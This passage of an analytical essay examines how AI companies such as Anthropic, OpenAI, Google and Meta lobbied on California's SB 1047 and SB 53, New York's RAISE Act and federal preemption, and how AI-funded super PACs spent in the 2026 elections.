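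The letter contained a long list of changes. Among other things, Anthropic wanted lawmakers to:

- abolish a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division
- delete a rule that cloud providers identify customers who buy large amounts of computing power
- narrow the protection for whistleblowers
- extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days

The company committed to supporting the bill if it got everything it asked for, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if it got only part of what it asked for.

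In August, lawmakers removed the proposed regulator from the bill and limited civil penalties to cases of catastrophic harm or imminent danger. They kept the rule for cloud providers, the 72-hour deadline and mandatory audits. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, thought companies like Anthropic could manage the burden. He agreed with OpenAI that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

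"Halfway" probably understates what Anthropic obtained. The LessWrong post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* found that lawmakers had fully or mostly granted five of the six major requests in Anthropic's July letter. Yet Anthropic did not endorse the bill, as its co-founder Jack Clark made clear when he published the August letter. This was within the terms it had set in July, but it gave Newsom a less definite signal than the August letter's arguments justified.

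Anthropic's changes also weakened the bill. In its July letter, Anthropic noted that companies skeptical of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril". The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen found that line "jaw-dropping", according to Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. His reaction is understandable, because people outside the company would be in peril too. Liability after a catastrophe deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose, and the damage could be far greater.

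Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building its own frontier models, posted on August 26 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass SB 1047. He asked for no changes to the bill. Some investors suspected that he wanted to hurt competitors, but the bill would have covered xAI's largest models too.

### The veto

Trade groups wrote to Newsom to oppose the bill. NetChoice (2024) and seven other organizations, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, asked for a veto, arguing that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse and that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) called regulatory efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but wrote that the bill had "missed the mark entirely" and that amendments could not fix it. The coalition objected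 to liability "regardless of culpability", shutdown requirements and the rule for cloud providers, among other things. In an earlier letter opposing the bill, it had cited its members' White House commitments, in effect using the promises as a reason not to legislate.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

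However, Newsom rejected the arguments that OpenAI and NetChoice had relied on most. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He then appointed a group of experts to propose a better approach.

### SB 53 as a second chance

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that group's report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it was a narrower, "light-touch" measure that relied on transparency. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and, with each new model, a report on the risks they assessed and what they did about them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who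 report dangers. It sets no standard for what a plan must contain, but a company must follow its published plan and faces civil penalties for violating the law.

SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no rule for cloud providers and no special liability for catastrophes. In July 2025 a committee added a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill that September, even though it still covered developers based on the computing power they used, which was close to his main complaint about SB 1047.

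Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53, like SB 1047, as codifying voluntary commitments, and the description fit SB 53 much better. A company that had objected only to the audits and liability in SB 1047 could support SB 53, which required little more than the company had promised in Seoul.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, calling it a "trust-but-verify" approach, and repeated that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Amodei had written much the same to Newsom a year before, though the Future of Life Institute treats the statement as a departure from Anthropic's earlier position. Anthropic did settle for less than it had sought in 2024, when it warned that transparency alone would allow companies to adopt very weak plans and called harder incentives, such as liability, essential. SB 53 penalizes companies for lying about their plans or ignoring them,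 but not for writing weak ones. Supporting a bill that contains only half of what one wants is normal in politics, and Anthropic had to change little because it already had a plan.

OpenAI never took a public position on SB 53 by name. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom urging California to "harmonize" its rules with federal and international ones. He proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute.

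Unlike OpenAI's 2024 letter, this proposal offered an alternative, and it had some merit. The Code covers much of the same ground, and filing two versions of the same report doesn't improve safety. But a company can sign the Code without complying with it, and California would have had no way to check. The federal option was even weaker, because OpenAI could have met a legal duty through a voluntary agreement with the Center that it was free to leave.

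Google's position is visible mainly through TechNet, a trade group it belongs to. TechNet opposed SB 53 as too broad and warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, although the bill allowed companies to redact both. The Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance from Meta or xAI.

SB 53 also tested the California Chamber of Commerce's statements about the need for safety regulation. The bill contained none of the provisions the Chamber had singled out when it requested a veto of SB 1047, yet by July 2025 the Chamber's coalition opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition already held that position when the committee proposed adding audits. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, which was consistent with their objection in 2024 to any regulation of how companies develop models.

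### Hypocrisy or an honest objection

Critics accused the companies of hypocrisy for promising safety and then fighting a safety law. The best reply is that a company can keep a promise and still think a particular law is badly drafted or that Congress should write it. The commitments partly support this reply. The signatories expected regulation to replace their promises eventually, but they never promised to support whichever bill came first. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with its having the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues.

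A company that sincerely objects to a bill's drafting should be able to say which words it would change, early enough for lawmakers to use the advice, and its opposition should soften when they do. Anthropic met this test with SB 1047 in 2024. Meta's letter on SB 1047 came early and named real problems, but SB 53 removed the liability and set no testing standard to meet, and Meta still did not publicly support it.

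If a company objects to state laws as such, its position on SB 53 doesn't show whether it would accept the same duties in a federal law. The LessWrong post suggested asking OpenAI whether its position was "Support if Federal", meaning that it would back the same duties in a national law. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, similarly asked the company to list the rules it wanted to be legally bound by. If OpenAI supported a federal bill with testing and publication duties, that would be strong evidence that it objects only to state regulation. Evidence that it was lobbying against such duties in Congress would show that it objects to the duties themselves. Wiener had reason to be suspicious. He told Obsolete that when he wrote California's net neutrality law, telecom companies insisted that the issue should be handled federally while making it impossible for Congress to act.

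OpenAI's support for another California bill in 2024, AB 3211, is weaker evidence of inconsistency than critics claimed. The bill would have required labels on AI-generated content, and OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 had named deepfakes as a proper subject for state law. But AB 3211 would also have affected products sold nationwide, so OpenAI was evidently willing to tolerate some of the patchwork of state laws it had warned about.

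### How the companies compare

The companies were more open about their lobbying in Sacramento than in Brussels. OpenAI's and Anthropic's full letters on SB 1047 were public almost at once, while the public learned of Google's and Meta's arguments mostly through quotations in news reports. OpenAI was less open in 2025, when it published a letter plainly aimed at SB 53 without mentioning the bill. Every company's record is also incomplete. The Nation (2024) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet while it was opposing SB 1047. Under the Erb Principles, each company is responsible for that lobbying. This is most awkward for Anthropic, because its dues helped fund a campaign against a bill that it had come to think was probably worth passing.

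Anthropic's political positions fit its promises best, because it supported a law requiring its competitors to do what it already did. Google, Meta and OpenAI broke no promises by opposing SB 1047. But corporate political responsibility also includes backing rules that would hold competitors to the same standard, and none of the three publicly supported SB 53, which required little beyond their own commitments. Musk's support for SB 1047 fit his long record of calling for AI regulation, although a single post is weak evidence of a company's policy.

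The companies differ more clearly in how much good faith they showed. Anthropic proposed specific changes and shifted its position when lawmakers made them. In 2024, OpenAI offered only federal bills that did not address the problem as an alternative, but in 2025 it offered a flawed but genuine one. Meta explained its objections but did not commit to a version it would accept, and Google's public record contains even less.

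The harm that SB 1047 would have prevented or caused is the hardest to judge. The bill would have made developers pay for more of the damage from a catastrophe, most of which would otherwise fall on people with no say in how the models are built. Opponents feared that startups and researchers would lose the free models they depend on. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill and Chinese open models took the lead anyway, though the law might have widened the gap.

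By this measure, Anthropic's record is mixed. It defended liability when its competitors would not, but it also helped remove the state's power to act against a dangerously weak safety plan before anyone was hurt. OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would have left the public with less information about the risks it faced. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill, and did not back SB 53, the milder one, so they did nothing on the public record to shift any of these burdens from the public to themselves.

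## Federal preemption and election spending in 2025 and 2026

Several of the companies that opposed California's bills said Congress should regulate AI instead. Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, a step known as federal preemption, which has given these companies many chances to show what they meant. AI companies, executives and investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, which decided who would write any national law.

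### Why powerful companies go into politics

Zingales's *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) explains why dominant companies have both more political power than small ones and more reason to seek it. A company in a perfectly competitive market has little power and little reason to seek it, because its profits are too thin to pay for lobbying and, according to ProMarket's summary of the paper, lobbying tends to cost more than the company's own share of the benefits. But contracts and laws cannot cover every situation, so they leave some profits open to dispute, and companies can pursue those profits by pressing legislators, regulators and courts.

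Market power gives a company political influence before it spends any money. Where bribery is illegal, a company can still offer officials a future job, but the offer is worth something only if the company survives, which a dominant company is more likely to do. Zingales writes that during the 2008 financial crisis, JPMorgan Chase could make such an offer credibly and Citigroup could not.

Market power also gives a company more profits to protect, since a government could tax or regulate them away. Zingales thinks this is easier when the company dominates because it was first rather than because its technology is better, since taking the profits then does little economic damage. In the Medici vicious circle, the company responds by seeking political power and using it to block competitors, which increases its market power and starts the process again.

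Zingales accepts some business involvement in politics, since a state that faces no organized opposition might seize property. Competition is part of the remedy for excessive corporate influence, because companies with conflicting interests in the same industry limit each other's power. According to the paper, a company gains influence through credible long-term promises, a hold over workers with rare skills, control over its public image, and the ability to present its self-interest as a noble idea. The last is easy to find in AI, where one side speaks of preventing catastrophe and the other of staying ahead of China.

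### Why small sums can mislead

In 2014, Google spent $16 million on lobbying, or 0.02 percent of its $80 billion in revenue. Zingales offers two reasons why such a powerful company might spend so little. The public interest is badly organized, so companies can win cheaply, and a credible threat can work without being carried out. He concludes that to detect corporate power, "we need to look at output, not inputs". One of his examples is US copyright, which Congress extended whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. The weakness of this method is that outcomes have many causes, and a company may get the law it wanted from legislators who already agreed with it.

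The same calculation gives an even smaller share for Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put the two developers' combined federal lobbying at $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI spent $1.2 million of that (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026), which leaves about $1.97 million for Anthropic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). If its lobbying spending stayed level that quarter, it was about 0.012 percent of revenue.

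But Anthropic also gave $20 million to a political group in late July. Including that gift raises its share of revenue for the quarter to about 0.13 percent, more than six times Google's. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) estimated in *The Political Power of Firms* that S&P 500 companies devoted an average of 0.05 percent of revenue to politics in 2015 and 2016, counting donations, lobbying, political connections and politically motivated charity. A quarter with such a large gift overstates Anthropic's usual share, but it shows how much political spending a count of lobbying alone can leave out.

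### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November. Congress again did not pass a ban.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed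 a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws that conflict with them, such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

None of these measures is a statute, and no court has ruled on the main legal theories. They may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original.

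The leading bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

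On November 19, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep laws that protect the public more. The difference matters most for future laws, because a floor would let a state tighten its rules after an accident. The earlier wording would prevent that even if the federal duties matched today's state laws. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects of the new wording.

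### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Google both asked for preemption in submissions to the White House in March 2025. OpenAI proposed relief from state laws for developers that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. OpenAI later became more accepting of state rules. In August it asked California to harmonize the state's rules, and in December it expressed support for New York's new AI safety law while still calling for a federal one.

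According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Meta also opposes separate state rules, which it and OpenAI have both criticized as a patchwork. Meta has spent its election money at the state level.

Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban. In a June 2025 opinion article in The New York Times, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the ban was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard. Anthropic has said since 2024 that federal rules would be preferable in principle, so it objects to preemption only when nothing adequate would replace the state laws.

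### The RAISE Act and Alex Bores

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Democratic Assembly member Alex Bores, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025. Trade groups opposed it, including the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53.

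By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose him as its first target, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The trade site Everything-PR reported that the network targeted him largely because of the RAISE Act and that it endorsed none of his rivals.

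Groups linked to Anthropic spent on the other side. In *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, Earle (2026) described a $10 million effort for Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action, a group Anthropic funds, gave to a PAC supporting him. Bores lost the June 2026 primary to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. The attacks may have hurt Bores, but Lasher was also a strong candidate who had been an aide to the congressman whose retirement opened the seat.

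The campaign may matter more for its effect on other legislators. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a company can discipline a politician by threatening to fund a challenger, and that if the politician gives in, no spending appears in the records. Defeating one sponsor makes that threat more credible to every legislator considering a similar bill.

### Lobbying and election money

Meta spends by far the most on lobbying of the four companies. In 2025 it spent $26.29 million, more than any other company. The table shows federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures are the Axios and Stan figures.

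| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | about $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

The AI developers are growing fastest. A year earlier, Anthropic had spent only $360,000 in the first quarter and OpenAI $560,000.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), used company disclosures to put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year before. The 22 percent increase implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1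 million, which is too high to be consistent with the other reports' figures for the three companies, so POGO's totals do not continue the series in the table.

Election money is larger, and the amount a group has raised doesn't show how much it has spent. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Through June, Leading the Future had spent about $24 million on primaries, including the race against Bores, according to an article published by Rep. Lieu's office. Brockman gave $25 million, and other donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the group's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules.

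Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two super PACs of its own, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

Public First Action supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days. It had spent about $20 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), and another $20 million in July. Altogether, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not reveal their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's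 *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### What the money bought in November

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and finds that most of their general election races were in safe seats. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

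The AI super PACs' largest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they supported also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Public First had an interest in that reading, and the Republicans' losses have another explanation. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever funded them. Chow does credit anger over AI data centers with helping Democrats in some races, and Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs had changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. But voters can oppose a local data center without supporting safety plans and incident reports.

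By Zingales's test of outcomes, the campaign for preemption has so far failed in Congress. It has had more success with the executive branch, although the order and the proposed statement may not survive in court. Leading the Future, which modeled itself on a cryptocurrency network that helped pass a major stablecoin law, has not yet achieved anything comparable.

### Is Greg Brockman's money OpenAI's?

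OpenAI says Brockman's gifts are personal. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Obsolete, the company said it does not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had given the group no funding or other support.

On its own, a gift from Brockman's private fortune falls outside the Erb legitimacy principle, which covers only company resources and management authority. The principle may apply to the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who took part in early conversations about the group and, according to WIRED, helped set it up. If he did so as part of his job, OpenAI contributed an executive's time and authority to creating the group. Lehane says he is no longer involved in its day-to-day operations and has given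 it no feedback since it launched.

Brockman weakened the separation between his donations and OpenAI by telling WIRED that the donations served the company's mission. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that people there see Leading the Future as "the real voice of OpenAI". A company cannot control how others interpret its executives' gifts, but it benefits if legislators think opposing it will bring attack ads.

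Research on other companies gives some reason to treat such gifts as corporate. Bombardini and Trebbi cite Edoardo Teso's finding that donations from a company's executives and directors to members of Congress rise by 11 percent when those members join committees that matter to the company. Bombardini and Trebbi therefore include personal gifts in their measure of corporate power, though they acknowledge that this errs toward overcounting. Teso's figure is an average across many companies, so it doesn't establish Brockman's motives.

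The gifts are best treated as Brockman's own, but OpenAI is answerable for Lehane's part in founding the group. Under the Erb Principles, a company should also act when a third party working on its behalf contradicts its positions. Leading the Future attacked the sponsor of a law that OpenAI had said it supported. A clear public objection to that campaign would have distanced OpenAI from the group more than a general statement that no group speaks for the company.

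The same standard applies to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee made the first large donation to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. That gift was also personal, and an ordinary employee has less authority to commit a company than its president does. The $40 million for Public First Action came from Anthropic itself and is plainly the company's political activity.

### The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic

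In October 2025, David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and argued that the resulting state laws were harming startups. Some members of Congress have since made similar accusations. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Carney (2026) goes further in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that the largest companies did not need to capture the regulations because they originated them.

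Amodei replied in a blog post that same month. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* noted that the post stressed Anthropic's cooperation with the administration. Amodei also answered the charge, writing that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main duties.

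The exemption for smaller developers is the better argument against the claim that Anthropic uses regulation to block competitors. The main duties in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover Anthropic and its largest rivals. Anthropic also spent much of 2024 trying to weaken SB 1047, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted regulation to keep competitors out.

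Anthropic may still have had a smaller advantage. It already wrote safety plans, so a law requiring them burdened it less than a large rival without them. But under CPR, companies should support this kind of rule, which keeps responsible conduct from becoming a handicap. The charge would be stronger if Anthropic supported requirements that applied to small developers or that only its own methods could meet.

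The same charge could be made against the campaign on the other side. A national law that canceled state duties without replacing them would benefit the companies that asked for it, as would the voluntary arrangement OpenAI proposed in 2025. Companies can profit from less regulation just as well as from more, but Sacks's accusation addresses only the benefits of more regulation.

### What the public can learn about each company

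Meta and Anthropic have given election money under their own names, and OpenAI says it has given none. All four companies disclose much less about what they ask of Congress. Federal lobbying reports list broad topics but, as Bombardini and Trebbi note, omit which officials a lobbyist approached and what the lobbyist said. The public therefore knows that OpenAI lobbied on copyright and cybersecurity, but not what it asked for.

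Public First Action, a pro-regulation group, does not have to name all its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized the pro-regulation side for relying on such groups. In May 2026, a complaint to the Federal Election Commission accused two of Leading the Future's super PACs of paying suppliers through shell companies to conceal their spending, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

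Anthropic has the clearest record of good faith on preemption, since it named the federal standard it would accept in place of state laws. OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws before they proposed binding federal duties of similar strength. Each company can now support or seek to amend a specific national bill, the FRONTIER Act. A company that still objected to a federal version of the duties in SB 53 could no longer cite the patchwork of state laws as its reason.

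### Do the rivals cancel each other out?

AI companies and their backers are now paying for both sides of the argument, which looks like the competition Becker described. That competition leads to efficient laws only if both sides are equally able to organize and pay, and if their lobbying does nothing except inform legislators.

The first condition comes closer to being met in AI than in most industries. Public First Action's $80 million is a substantial counterweight to Leading the Future's $140 million, and without it supporters of state safety laws would have had far less to spend. But this balance depends on Anthropic and other wealthy donors. When AI companies agree with each other, as they may on using copyrighted work to train models, the public has no wealthy ally. Voters worried about data centers had to rely on how many of them there were, rather than on money.

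The second condition fails because attack ads do not inform legislators about a bill. Neither do the TikTok videos about the threat from China that Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister organization, offered influencers $5,000 each to make. The spending looks more like the arms race that Zingales described. Research that Bombardini and Trebbi review found that super PACs on the left and right largely offset each other's effect on elections, while candidates grow more dependent on donors. A legislator who needs one AI company's money to survive an attack funded by another company's president depends on the industry whichever side wins.
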